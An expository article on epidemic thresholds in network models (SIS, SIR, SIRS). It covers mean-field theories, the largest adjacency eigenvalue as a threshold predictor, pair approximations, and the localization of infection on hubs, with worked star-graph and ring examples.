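# Epidemic thresholds on networks with hubs: eigenvalue predictions, localization and the difference between SIS and SIR

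## Infection models, hubs and the meaning of a threshold

An epidemic threshold is the infection rate that separates infections that die out quickly from those that persist or reach a large part of a population. Classical epidemiologists calculate it by assuming that people meet at random. Network models instead represent people, computers or other units as nodes, and an infection can pass only along the links between them. The threshold then depends on the shape of the network, particularly its hubs, the few nodes with very many links. Researchers apply these models to pathogens, information and the adoption of innovations, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) surveys the results.

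### Three models of infection

At any moment a node is susceptible (S), infected (I) or recovered and immune (R). Changes of state happen at random, each at some rate; a rate of r means an average wait of 1/r. A susceptible node with m infected neighbours becomes infected at rate λm, where λ is the infection rate along a single link. An infected node recovers at rate 1, so the unit of time is the average length of an infection. The models differ in what recovery brings:

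- SIS: the node is susceptible again at once.
- SIR: the node is immune for good.
- SIRS: the node is immune for a time, and becomes susceptible again at rate ω.

When λ = 0.25, a susceptible node with two infected neighbours becomes infected at rate 0.5, which takes two units of time on average if both neighbours stay infected. Its own infection lasts one unit on average, and during that time it transmits to each susceptible neighbour at rate 0.25. Under SIS it is then immediately susceptible again, perhaps to a neighbour that caught the infection from it. Under SIR it can never be reinfected. Under SIRS with ω = 0.2 it stays immune for five units on average and then becomes susceptible again. *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power-Law Networks* (He, Dhara and Mukherjee, 2026) treats SIRS as the general case, where ω = 0 gives SIR and infinite ω gives SIS.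 It also points out that SIR differs from the other two because a link can transmit the infection at most once in SIR, but repeatedly in SIS and SIRS.

Probability theorists call the SIS model the contact process, the name Theodore Harris gave it on a regular lattice in 1974. Physicists often use the same name for a different model, in which an infected node picks one neighbour at a time, so a hub with a thousand links transmits no more often than a node with two. *An overview of epidemic models with phase transitions to absorbing states* (Mata, 2020) reviews both models. The proofs about SIS use the name in Harris's sense, in which a hub transmits along all its links at full rate.

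### Degrees, hubs and random networks

The degree k of a node is its number of links. An adjacency matrix records the whole network: it has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. For a star graph of five nodes, a centre linked to four leaves, it looks like this:

| | Centre | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
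| Leaf 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of the adjacency matrix adds up to the degree of its node. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every node so that replacing each number with the sum of the numbers on the neighbouring nodes multiplies them all by the same factor. That factor is the eigenvalue. For the star with four leaves, one eigenvector has 2 on the centre and 1 on each leaf. The centre receives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and each leaf receives 2, so every number doubles. The factor 2 is the largest eigenvalue of the star, written Λ₁. A ring of five nodes also has Λ₁ = 2, but the corresponding eigenvector has the same number on every node.

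The adjacency matrix of a star with k leaves has largest eigenvalue Λ₁ = √k. *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks* (Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2012) uses the star as a test case. With 100 leaves, Λ₁ is 10, although the average degree is just under 2. A single hub can therefore raise Λ₁ far above the average degree. One common approximation puts the SIS threshold at 1/Λ₁, so such a hub also lowers the predicted threshold.

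Many real networks have a few hubs and many nodes of low degree. The usual description is a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree k falls as k^(−γ). With γ = 3, doubling the degree divides the share by eight. The exponents of many real networks lie between 2 and 3, according to Pastor-Satorras and colleagues. Larger γ means fewer hubs, but for any γ the degree of the largest hub grows with the size of the network. The share of nodes with degree k or more falls as k^(−(γ−1)), so in a network of N nodes the expected number of such nodes drops to about one when k is near N^(1/(γ−1)), which is the typical degree of the largest hub.

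Theorists generate random networks of this kind with the configuration model. They draw each node's degree from the chosen distribution, ensuring that the degrees sum to an even number. They then give each node that many half-links and join the half-links in pairs uniformly at random. Some pairs may join a node to itself or duplicate an existing link. For γ above 3, the probability that a network has neither defect stays above a positive constant as the network grows, while for γ of 3 or less it falls to zero, as He and colleagues note. Simulations often use a variant, described by Mata, that forbids such pairs and caps every degree at √N. The cap keeps the degrees of neighbouring nodes uncorrelated.

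A node of degree k has k half-links. Because half-links are paired at random, a link followed at random leads to that node k times as often as to a node of degree 1. Neighbours therefore tend to have higher degrees than nodes picked at random, and most of the later calculations rely on this.

### When every epidemic ends

In a finite network, an SIS epidemic always dies out eventually, however high λ is. There is always some chance that every infected node recovers before any of them transmits, and once no node is infected, nothing can restart the infection. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009) show in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions* that, from any starting state, a network of N nodes becomes free of infection within one unit of time with probability at least e^(−cN), for some constant c. An SIS epidemic on such a network therefore cannot be expected to last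 much longer than e^(cN).

A threshold for SIS therefore has to concern how long the infection lasts. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, define it on a finite network as the value of λ that separates two regimes of survival time, the time until no node is infected. Survival time grows like log N below the threshold and like e^(N^a), for some a > 0, above it. The logarithm arises because, if the number of infected nodes shrinks by a constant factor in each unit of time, an epidemic that starts with all N nodes infected needs a time proportional to log N to fall below one infected node.

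Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, proved a bound of this kind. Whenever λ is below 1/Λ₁, the average survival time is at most

(log N + 1) / (1 − λΛ₁).

For a million nodes and λΛ₁ = 0.5, the bound is just under 30 units of time. In the other regime, with a = 1/2, the survival time would be of the order of e^1000, so the epidemic would in practice be indistinguishable from a permanent one.

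The split is not always this clean. *Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees* (Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues, 2019) studies random graphs whose degree distribution has an exponentially thin tail. When λ is small and every node starts infected, the infection survives for a time N^(1+o(1)), roughly proportional to N. When λ is large, the survival time is exponential in N. Recent proofs therefore distinguish polynomial from exponential survival, for SIRS as well as SIS.

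An SIR infection uses up susceptible nodes and stops at every value of λ, so survival time is the wrong measure. The threshold instead concerns the outbreak's final size, the number of nodes ever infected. Below the threshold, an outbreak from a small seed reaches a negligible share of a large network, while above it the outbreak has a real chance of reaching a finite share, though it may still die out after infecting only a few nodes. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2008) states its results in terms of this final size.

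Strictly speaking, both kinds of threshold exist only in the limit of ever larger networks. A "zero threshold" means that for every fixed λ above zero, all sufficiently large networks of the family sustain the infection. On a given network, a weak enough infection may still die out.

### The mean-field starting point

The first calculations for networks with hubs came from heterogeneous mean-field theory, which ignores who is linked to whom and keeps only the degrees. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, introduced it for SIS in 2001, together with an analysis of data on computer viruses. Let ρ_k be the probability that a node of degree k is infected, and let Θ be the probability that a link followed at random leads to an infected node. Then

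dρ_k/dt = −ρ_k + λk(1 − ρ_k)Θ.

The first term is recovery. The second is infection, which requires a susceptible node and an infected neighbour at the end of one of its k links. When infection is rare, the factor 1 − ρ_k is close to 1. Averaging the equation over the nodes at the ends of random links, with weights proportional to k, turns it into

dΘ/dt = (λE[k²]/E[k] − 1)Θ,

where E[k] is the average degree and E[k²] the average squared degree. Infection grows if the bracket is positive, so the SIS threshold is

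λ = E[k] / E[k²].

If every node has the same degree k, this reduces to 1/k. Variation in degree makes E[k²] larger and the threshold lower.

The SIR calculation needs one correction. An infected node cannot pass the infection back to the neighbour that infected it, since that neighbour is infected or immune. A node of degree k thus has only k − 1 useful links, and the threshold becomes

λ = E[k] / (E[k²] − E[k]).

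In SIR, the probability that an infected node transmits along a given link before recovering is λ/(1 + λ), but the formula above uses λ instead. Using the correct probability gives the exact threshold for large random networks, E[k]/(E[k²] − 2E[k]), as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues show. This threshold is somewhat higher than the one above, but it vanishes in the same cases.

Under a power law, E[k²] is a sum of terms proportional to k^(2−γ). The sum is infinite when γ is 3 or less, so both mean-field thresholds shrink to zero as the network grows. When γ exceeds 3, the sum is finite and both thresholds stay positive. With γ = 4.5 and a minimum degree of 3, for example, they are about 0.23 for SIS and 0.3 for SIR, however large the network. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same boundary at γ = 3 for SIS and a second at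 γ = 4, above which the infected share rises linearly from the threshold.

Ferreira and colleagues recall that physicists considered the SIS formula essentially correct for almost a decade, although nobody had systematically tested its accuracy. In this view, hubs determine the outcome up to γ = 3, and above that value a network behaves much like a population that mixes at random.

### Fixed and constantly redrawn networks

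Heterogeneous mean-field theory is exact for annealed networks, in which all links are redrawn at random after every change of state while each node keeps its degree. A hub that has just infected a neighbour almost certainly has no link to it a moment later, so the neighbour cannot return the infection. The states of linked nodes are therefore independent, as the theory assumes. In a quenched network the links stay fixed, so the same neighbours remain attached to the hub and can reinfect it after it recovers.

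The averaging also hides the largest hub. In a network of a million nodes with γ = 3.5 and a minimum degree of 3, the largest hub has roughly 650 links. It contributes 650² divided by a million, or about 0.4, to an average squared degree of a little over 30. Removing the hub barely changes the mean-field threshold of about 0.14. As the network grows, the hub's contribution shrinks towards zero, even though the hub gets larger. The formula therefore can't be used to determine whether 650 fixed neighbours can keep an infection going around their hub at λ = 0.1.

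Whether a fixed or a changing network is the better model depends on what is spreading. The links of the Internet change slowly compared with an infection, so a fixed network is a fair approximation. Because human contacts change over short periods, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras concluded that results on quenched (fixed) networks are of limited interest for real diseases, even though their own paper argued for a zero SIS threshold on such networks. *Phase transition of the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics on time-varying configuration model networks* (2017) treats the intermediate case, in which contacts change at a speed comparable to that of the infection.

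### The question for γ above 3

For SIR, mean-field theory and the exact calculation agree that the threshold is positive when γ exceeds 3. For SIS on fixed networks, researchers have disputed whether the threshold also stays positive when γ exceeds 3 or falls to zero because the largest hub grows without limit. Chatterjee and Durrett proved in 2009 that it is zero, but their theorem gave physicists no simple explanation of why, and the dispute continued. *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks* (2012) held that random fluctuations in the number of infected nodes, which mean-field theory leaves out, can extinguish the infection at low λ. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) argued that the threshold is zero for every small-world random network whose degree distribution decays more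 slowly than an exponential.

Four kinds of evidence are available. An approximation yields a formula and often a mechanism, but its error is unknown until someone checks it against the exact process. A simulation runs the exact process, but only at finite size, where a threshold that vanishes slowly can look like one that settles at a positive value. If the threshold falls as one over the square root of the largest degree, then at γ = 4.5 it takes 128 times as many nodes to halve it. A proof covers the limit of infinite size, which no simulation reaches, but it applies only to the random graphs in its assumptions and may be a poor guide to a network of ten thousand nodes. Proofs can also overturn a consensus. Physicists had conjectured a positive threshold for SIRS from simulations and mean-field arguments, and He and colleagues disproved it in 2026. Experiments on real systems, such as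 AI agents that keep text in memory, involve too few nodes to locate a threshold in this sense. They can measure whether an infected node recovers, how long recovery takes and whether the same infection can take hold again, which is what we need to know to choose between SIS, SIR and SIRS.

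## Mean-field theory: the SIS threshold from the largest adjacency eigenvalue

Quenched mean-field theory uses the actual network, whereas heterogeneous mean-field theory uses an average, and it gives an SIS threshold of 1/Λ₁. Each of the N nodes is either infected or susceptible, so the exact process has 2^N possible states, which is too many to track even for a network of 300 nodes. The theory approximates this process with N equations, one for each node.

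### One equation per node

Let ρ_i be the probability that node i is infected, and let A_ij be the entry of the adjacency matrix for nodes i and j. The exact equation for node i is

dρ_i/dt = −ρ_i + λ Σ_j A_ij P(i susceptible, j infected).

The sum requires joint probabilities for pairs of nodes. Van Mieghem (2014) shows in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* that the equations for pairs depend on triples, those for triples on groups of four, and so on up to all N nodes.

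Quenched mean-field theory stops at single nodes by treating the states of neighbours as independent. The joint probability becomes (1 − ρ_i)ρ_j, and the equation becomes

dρ_i/dt = −ρ_i + λ(1 − ρ_i) Σ_j A_ij ρ_j.

When infection is rare, 1 − ρ_i is close to 1, which leaves a linear equation:

dρ_i/dt = −ρ_i + λ Σ_j A_ij ρ_j.

Suppose that the infection probabilities are proportional to an eigenvector of the adjacency matrix with eigenvalue Λ. The sum over neighbours then equals Λρ_i at every node, so that

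dρ_i/dt = (λΛ − 1)ρ_i.

The pattern keeps its shape and grows or shrinks at rate λΛ − 1. Any other starting pattern is a mixture of eigenvectors, each with its own rate, and the eigenvector belonging to Λ₁ has the highest. On a connected network this eigenvector is positive at every node, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, so every initial infection contains some of it. The infection therefore grows if λΛ₁ − 1 is positive and dies out if it is negative. The threshold is

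λ = 1/Λ₁.

For the star with four leaves, where Λ₁ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. At λ = 0.6 a rare infection grows at rate 0.2, and at λ = 0.4 it shrinks at the same rate. The ring of five nodes has the same threshold, although it has no hub.

Yang Wang and co-authors derived this result in 2003 for a version of SIS that advances in small time steps. The journal version, *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008), cites as a precedent a 1984 model by Hethcote and Yorke, which divides a population into groups and obtains the threshold from the largest eigenvalue of a group-to-group matrix. Boguñá and Pastor-Satorras had found a similar rule in *Epidemic spreading in correlated complex networks* (2002) for networks in which the degrees of neighbouring nodes are correlated. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij published the continuous-time equations in 2009 as the N-intertwined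 model. *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks* (2011) points out that the mean-field step is the model's only approximation. Later work, such as *Optimal Vaccine Allocation to Control Epidemic Outbreaks in Arbitrary Networks* (2013), builds on the same N equations.

Heterogeneous mean-field theory is the special case in which links are constantly redrawn, so A_ij is replaced by the probability k_i k_j/(N E[k]) that nodes i and j share a link. This averaged matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, E[k²]/E[k], whose inverse is the threshold E[k]/E[k²] from the previous section. Averaging discards every other eigenvalue, including any that a single large hub produces. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras attribute the failure of heterogeneous mean-field theory on fixed networks to this loss, not to the neglect of correlations between neighbours.

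### A lower bound on the exact threshold

Part of the result survives without the independence assumption. The probability that i is susceptible and j infected equals ρ_j minus the probability that both are infected, so the exact equation can also be written as

dρ_i/dt = −ρ_i + λ Σ_j A_ij ρ_j − λ Σ_j A_ij P(i and j both infected).

The last sum can only slow the infection. Dropping it leaves the linear equation above, so the solution of that equation is an upper bound on the true infection probabilities. When λ is below 1/Λ₁, this bound decays exponentially, and the true probabilities must decay with it. The exact threshold is therefore at least 1/Λ₁ on every network.

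The same argument bounds how long the infection lasts. If all N nodes start infected, the expected number still infected at time t is at most N e^(−(1 − λΛ₁)t). The probability that at least one node is still infected is at most the smaller of this number and 1. Integrating that smaller value over time gives Ganesh and colleagues' bound on average survival time from the previous section.

The argument does not establish what happens above 1/Λ₁, because an infection can die out even when the upper bound on it grows. Van Mieghem stresses that 1/Λ₁ equals the threshold in the approximation but is only a lower bound in the exact model. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that the threshold is exactly 1/Λ₁, but their proof concerns their approximate equations. The accuracy of the bound depends on the network. Its relative error shrinks as 1/√N on a complete graph, where every node has a link to every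 other, but does not shrink on a star.

For someone defending a network, the lower bound is the useful half of the result, because keeping λ below 1/Λ₁ rules out a long epidemic. The bound also applies to SIR, because immune nodes only add another negative term to the equation. From the same starting state, a node is never more likely to be infected at any moment under SIR than under SIS, so the SIR threshold cannot be lower than the SIS threshold.

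### The predicted threshold on power-law networks

Predicting the threshold 1/Λ₁ for power-law networks requires knowing how Λ₁ grows with network size. Chung, Lu and Vu calculated this in 2003 for a class of random graphs with given degrees. Up to constants of order one, Λ₁ is the larger of √k_max and E[k²]/E[k], where k_max is the largest degree.

The first comes from the largest hub. The hub and its neighbours form a star inside the network, and since extra links never lower Λ₁, the whole network has Λ₁ of at least √k_max. The second comes from the many well-connected nodes together, and is the eigenvalue of the averaged matrix. For γ between 2 and 3 it grows as k_max^(3−γ), which outpaces √k_max only if 3 − γ exceeds 1/2. The switch is therefore at γ = 5/2, not at 3. For networks with degrees capped at √N, the two theories give thresholds that scale with N as follows:

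| Degree exponent | Λ₁ follows | Heterogeneous mean-field threshold | Quenched mean-field threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 < γ < 5/2 | E[k²]/E[k] | N^(−(3−γ)/2) | N^(−(3−γ)/2) |
| 5/2 < γ < 3 | √k_max | N^(−(3−γ)/2) | N^(−1/4) |
| γ > 3 | √k_max | constant | N^(−1/(2(γ−1))) |

At γ = 2.75, a network 10,000 times larger has a threshold about 3 times lower under the heterogeneous theory and 10 times lower under the quenched one. Above γ = 3, the heterogeneous threshold stays above zero as the network grows. The quenched threshold vanishes for every γ, because the largest degree keeps growing.

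The hub in the previous section has 650 links, and 1/√650 is about 0.04. Quenched mean-field theory therefore predicts that the infection persists at λ = 0.1, which is below the heterogeneous threshold.

The Chung–Lu–Vu result applies only when either √k_max or E[k²]/E[k] exceeds the other by a factor that includes logarithms of N. For Λ₁ to follow √k_max, this factor is (log N)², which is about 190 for a million nodes. At γ = 4.5 and a minimum degree of 3, √k_max is only about three times E[k²]/E[k]. The formula for Λ₁ is therefore not guaranteed at any size that can be simulated. However, the inequality Λ₁ ≥ √k_max holds at all sizes, which is enough to make 1/Λ₁ approach zero as k_max grows.

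Because 1/Λ₁ is only a lower bound on the exact SIS threshold, the threshold can stay positive even when 1/Λ₁ goes to zero. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras therefore went too far in concluding that the threshold vanishes on any network whose largest degree grows without limit. Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes is linked with the same probability, are a counterexample. Their largest degree grows slowly with N, so 1/Λ₁ goes to zero. But their degree distribution has an exponentially thin tail, and for such graphs the result of Bhamidi and colleagues implies that an epidemic can survive exponentially long only if λ exceeds a positive value. Chatterjee and Durrett proved that the prediction of zero is correct for power-law random graphs, which the lower bound alone could not establish.

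### The star graph

On a star with k leaves, the leading eigenvector has one value at the centre, v_c, and another at every leaf, v_l. The eigenvalue equation is k v_l = Λv_c at the centre and v_c = Λv_l at each leaf, so Λ² = k and the largest eigenvalue is Λ₁ = √k. With 10,000 leaves, Λ₁ is 100 and the predicted threshold is 1/Λ₁ = 0.01. Heterogeneous mean-field theory predicts 2/(k + 1), or about 0.0002, because it treats the links as if they were redrawn at random, which would often join the hub to itself.

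The star is simple enough to solve above the threshold too. Let ρ_c and ρ_l be the infection probabilities of the centre and of a leaf. In the steady state, recovery balances infection at both:

ρ_c = λk(1 − ρ_c)ρ_l and ρ_l = λ(1 − ρ_l)ρ_c.

The second equation gives ρ_l = λρ_c/(1 + λρ_c). Substituting this into the first and dividing by ρ_c leaves 1 + λρ_c = λ²k(1 − ρ_c), from which

ρ_c = (λ²k − 1) / (λ(1 + λk)) and ρ_l = (λ²k − 1) / (λk(1 + λ)).

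Both are positive only if λ²k exceeds 1, which is again λ > 1/√k. When λ is small, the centre infects about λk leaves during one infection of average length, and each of those leaves transmits back with a probability of about λ, so λ²k is approximately the expected number of return transmissions.

With 10,000 leaves and λ = 0.02, λ²k is 4. The centre is infected about 75% of the time and each leaf about 1.5% of the time, so about 147 leaves are infected at any moment. At λ = 0.011, just above the threshold, the centre is infected 17% of the time and about 19 leaves are infected at any moment.

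In the mean-field equations these levels last forever. In the exact process the centre is either infected or susceptible, and the epidemic ends if all the infected leaves recover while it is susceptible. Determining how long this takes requires simulations and proofs. The equations also overestimate transmission from the leaves back to the centre, because infected leaves are most numerous while the centre is already infected, when transmission to it has no effect.

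### Correcting for correlated neighbours

Pair approximations deal with these wasted transmissions. Mata and Ferreira (2013), in *Pair quenched mean-field theory for the susceptible-infected-susceptible model on complex networks*, keep the joint probabilities of linked nodes as unknowns and approximate only the triples. For a node j with neighbours i and l, they set

P(i, j, l) ≈ P(i, j) P(j, l) / P(j),

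which treats i and l as independent once the state of j is given. For rare infection that changes slowly, the pair equations then give

P(i and j both infected) ≈ λ(ρ_i + ρ_j) / (2 + 2λ).

In quenched mean-field theory this probability is ρ_iρ_j, which is negligible when both factors are small. In the pair theory it is proportional to the infection probabilities themselves, so it does not drop out near the threshold. Inserting it into the exact equation for node i gives

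dρ_i/dt = −(1 + λ²k_i/(2 + 2λ)) ρ_i + (λ(2 + λ)/(2 + 2λ)) Σ_j A_ij ρ_j.

The extra loss grows with the node's degree k_i. The threshold is the λ at which the largest eigenvalue of this linear system reaches zero, and it no longer depends on Λ₁ alone.

If every node has degree m, the condition reduces to λ = 1/(m − 1). For a star with k leaves it becomes

λ = (1 + √(2k − 1)) / (k − 1),

or about √(2/k) when k is large. With 10,000 leaves the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.0142. To test such values, Ferreira and colleagues and then Mata and Ferreira simulated the exact process, putting the network back into an earlier infected state whenever the infection died out. They took as the threshold the λ at which the number of infected nodes fluctuated most relative to its average.

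| Network | 1/Λ₁ | Pair theory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, every degree 3 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.542 |
| Random, every degree 6 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.203 |
| Star with k leaves | 1/√k | about 1.41/√k | about 1.5/√k |

All the simulated thresholds lie above 1/Λ₁, as the lower bound requires. They also contradict an upper bound that Van Mieghem derives for any large network, roughly one over the smallest degree. For random networks in which every node has degree 3, the bound would be 0.33, well below the simulated threshold of 0.54. The derivation assumes that the probability of an infected node's neighbour also being infected is highest on a complete graph, but it is much higher on a sparse network.

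On power-law networks, how much the pair theory improves accuracy depends on the exponent γ. At γ = 2.25, all the theories nearly coincide and match the simulations. At γ = 2.75, the error falls from about 30% to less than 8%. At γ = 3.5, the error for the transition associated with the largest hub falls from about 40% to less than 10%. Large networks at γ = 3.5 also show a second transition at higher λ, close to the heterogeneous threshold, which the pair theory does not predict. Where the hub dominates, links among its neighbours barely affect the threshold. For example, joining the leaves of a star in a ring changes the pair threshold from √(2/k) to about √(2/k) − 3/k.

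The correction thus changes the constant but not the scaling, and the predicted threshold still vanishes for every γ. *Solving the Dynamic Correlation Problem of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Networks* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2016) instead groups nodes by degree and allows an infected node to have more infected neighbours than a susceptible node has. This gives an SIS threshold of E[k]/(E[k²] − E[k]), which stays positive when γ exceeds 3 and agrees with the pair theory if all degrees are equal.

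The disagreement comes from Cai and colleagues' assumption that a neighbour of a susceptible node is equally likely to be infected whatever that node's degree. But a hub that has just recovered has many neighbours that it infected, which can reinfect it. Their method matches simulated thresholds better than 1/Λ₁ does on Erdős–Rényi graphs and on networks with γ = 2.7. Neither case tests the claim about γ above 3, which Chatterjee and Durrett's proof rules out for power-law random graphs.

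### One eigenvalue for every epidemic model

The derivation of 1/Λ₁ does not depend on what happens after recovery, which suggests that the same threshold might apply with immunity. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) claim that the threshold on any network depends only on Λ₁ and a constant set by the epidemic model. They give the threshold as λΛ₁ = 1 for SIS, SIR and SIRS, whatever the immunity-loss rate ω. In a later version, they extend the claim to more than 25 models.

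The method linearizes the equations around the state without infection. Near that state almost every node is susceptible, and immune nodes enter the equations only through products of small probabilities, which linearization drops. Immunity affects the threshold only if nodes acquire it before they are infected. If a vaccine immunizes susceptible nodes at rate θ and this immunity wears off at rate ω, a share ω/(ω + θ) of nodes is susceptible when the infection arrives. The threshold condition becomes λΛ₁ω/(ω + θ) = 1, so the threshold doubles when the two rates are equal.

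The theorem itself gives a sufficient condition for the infection to die out, and for SIR Draief and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for the exact process. Let p = λ/(1 + λ) be the probability of transmission along a link in SIR. If pΛ₁ is below 1 and n₀ nodes start infected, the expected number of nodes ever infected is at most

√(N n₀) / (1 − pΛ₁).

For one initial case among a million nodes and pΛ₁ = 0.5, that is 2,000 nodes, or 0.2% of the network.

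The claim fails in the other direction, because an SIR outbreak can stay small when λ exceeds 1/Λ₁. Draief and colleagues give two counterexamples. On a ring, Λ₁ is 2, so the supposed threshold is 0.5. The infection can only spread outward from its starting point, and it stops on each side at the first failed transmission. If each transmission succeeds with probability p, a node d steps away is infected with probability p^d. Summing these probabilities over all nodes gives an expected outbreak of 1 + 2λ nodes on a very large ring. Even at λ = 9, eighteen times the supposed threshold, the average outbreak has 19 nodes, whether the ring has a thousand nodes or a billion.

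On a star with k leaves, an infected centre infects each leaf with probability p and then becomes immune, and no leaf can infect another. The expected outbreak is 1 + pk nodes, which increases smoothly with λ. With 10,000 leaves, it is about 100 nodes at λ = 0.01 and 197 at λ = 0.02, with no abrupt change at 1/Λ₁ = 0.01. If λ stays at 2/√k as k grows, the infected share of the star shrinks to zero. Prakash and colleagues infer from their result that a network behaves as if every node had degree Λ₁. The star with 10,000 leaves would then resemble a network with 100 links per node, where an SIR infection at twice the threshold reaches a share of the nodes that does not shrink to zero as the network grows.

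Power-law networks with γ above 3 are a more realistic example of the prediction failing for SIR. The SIR threshold stays positive on these networks while 1/Λ₁ goes to zero, and SIR simulations by Castellano and Pastor-Satorras at γ = 4.5 agree with the positive value. For SIRS, He and colleagues proved in 2026 that the threshold does vanish on power-law networks, as predicted, though linearization could not have shown this.

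Prakash and colleagues found the predicted threshold in simulations of SIR, SIRS and two models with an incubation period, all on one map of the Internet with 3,995 nodes and 15,420 links. Simulations on a single network cannot show how the threshold changes with network size. Internet maps of this type also tend to have γ between 2 and 5/2. In that range, Λ₁ is close to E[k²]/E[k] and the mean-field thresholds for SIS and SIR almost coincide, so the simulations could hardly have distinguished between them.

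Caravelli (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, defines both SIS and SIR but still gives 1/Λ₁ as the epidemic threshold without distinguishing them. He also interprets this threshold through a sum over walks, which are routes along links that may revisit nodes. The number of walks of length t grows as Λ₁^t, and each has weight λ^t, so the sum diverges at λ = 1/Λ₁. An SIS infection can follow any such walk, but an SIR infection can follow only paths, which never visit a node twice, as Van Mieghem notes. On a star, no path has more than two links, so the value Λ₁ = √k comes entirely from walks that keep returning to the centre. An SIR infection cannot follow these walks because recovered nodes are immune.

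## Localization: when the leading eigenvector sits on one hub

Quenched mean-field theory also predicts where the infection will be. Just above λ = 1/Λ₁, only the pattern belonging to the largest eigenvalue grows, so each node's infection probability is proportional to its entry in the leading eigenvector. On a ring, all the entries are equal and the infection covers the whole network. When a network contains a large star, nearly all of the eigenvector's weight can lie on the hub and its neighbours. The theory then gives a very low threshold but doesn't predict an epidemic beyond those nodes.

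### Measuring localization

The inverse participation ratio measures how concentrated an eigenvector is. Scale the entries v_i so that their squares add up to 1. Each square is then the node's share of the total weight, and the ratio is

Y = Σ_i v_i⁴.

If all N nodes have the same degree, every entry is 1/√N, so Y = N × 1/N² = 1/N. On a star with k leaves, the centre has the entry 1/√2 and each leaf 1/√(2k). The centre therefore holds half the weight and the leaves share the other half:

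Y = 1/4 + k × 1/(4k²) = (1 + 1/k)/4.

With 10,000 leaves, Y is 0.250025, nearly all of it from the centre. It stays close to 1/4 however large the star becomes.

If m nodes share the weight equally, Y is 1/m, so a Y of 0.01 suggests that about a hundred nodes hold most of the weight. Whether a hundred is few depends on the size of the network, so theorists calculate Y for networks of increasing size N. If Y falls as 1/N, the weight is spread across the whole network. If Y settles at a constant, a few nodes keep a fixed part of the weight. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2015), in *Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks*, describe an intermediate case, in which Y falls more slowly than 1/N. The weight then sits on a group of nodes that grows with the network but makes up a shrinking share of it.

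### The infected share just above 1/Λ₁

Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2012), in *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks*, used the eigenvector to calculate how many nodes are infected just above the predicted threshold. In the steady state, the mean-field equations become

ρ_i = λ(1 − ρ_i) Σ_j A_ij ρ_j.

Near the threshold, ρ_i is close to c v_i, where c is an unknown overall level. Inserting this, multiplying both sides by v_i and summing over all nodes gives

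1 = λΛ₁(1 − c Σ v_i³).

When λΛ₁ is only slightly above 1, c is therefore about (λΛ₁ − 1)/Σ v_i³. The infected share ρ is the average of c v_i over the N nodes:

ρ ≈ a(λΛ₁ − 1), where a = Σ v_i / (N Σ v_i³).

In a network where every node has the same degree, Σ v_i is √N and Σ v_i³ is 1/√N, so a = 1. An infection rate 5% above the threshold then infects about 5% of the nodes, or 50,000 in a million.

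Suppose a network of a million nodes contains a star with k = 10,000 leaves, and the rest of the network has negligible weight in the leading eigenvector. The eigenvector's entries add up to (1 + √k)/√2, about 71, and their cubes to (1 + 1/√k)/(2√2), about 0.36. The ratio of the two sums is exactly 2√k = 200, so a = 200/1,000,000 = 0.0002. At 5% above the threshold, about 10 of the million nodes are infected.

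Goltsev and colleagues concluded that a localized eigenvector indicates activity around a hub, not an epidemic that infects a finite share of the network, which they said develops gradually at higher λ. Their example is a random network of 100,000 nodes with γ = 4 and an average degree of 10, whose largest hub has 323 links. They measured Λ₁ = 18.47, Y = 0.21 and a = 0.0017, so an infection rate 5% above 1/Λ₁ would infect eight or nine nodes. The second eigenvector is concentrated on the second-largest hub, which has 254 links. The third, with an eigenvalue of about 15.3, is the first to spread across the whole network. Wei and Wang (2017), in *Susceptible-infected-susceptible model on networks with eigenvector localization*, take the argument to mean that the true threshold is the inverse of this third eigenvalue, or 0.065 here, instead of 1/Λ₁, which is 0.054. For γ above 3, this threshold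 would stay positive as the network grows, as heterogeneous mean-field theory predicts.

The leading eigenvector concentrates on a hub only if the hub has enough links compared with the nodes around it. On an infinite tree where every other node has degree m, a hub with k links produces the eigenvalue k/√(k − m + 1). This exceeds m, the eigenvalue of the tree without the hub, only if k is greater than m(m − 1). With m = 6, the hub needs more than 30 links. *Localization and centrality in networks* (2014) shows the change in million-node random networks with an average degree of 10. A hub with 70 links has only a modestly larger entry in the eigenvector than other nodes, whereas a hub with 120 links dominates it. The corresponding formula predicts that the change occurs at 110 links. In the example with γ = 4, it occurs at about 214 links. Small networks of that kind seldom have a hub that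 large, so localization appears only as the networks grow.

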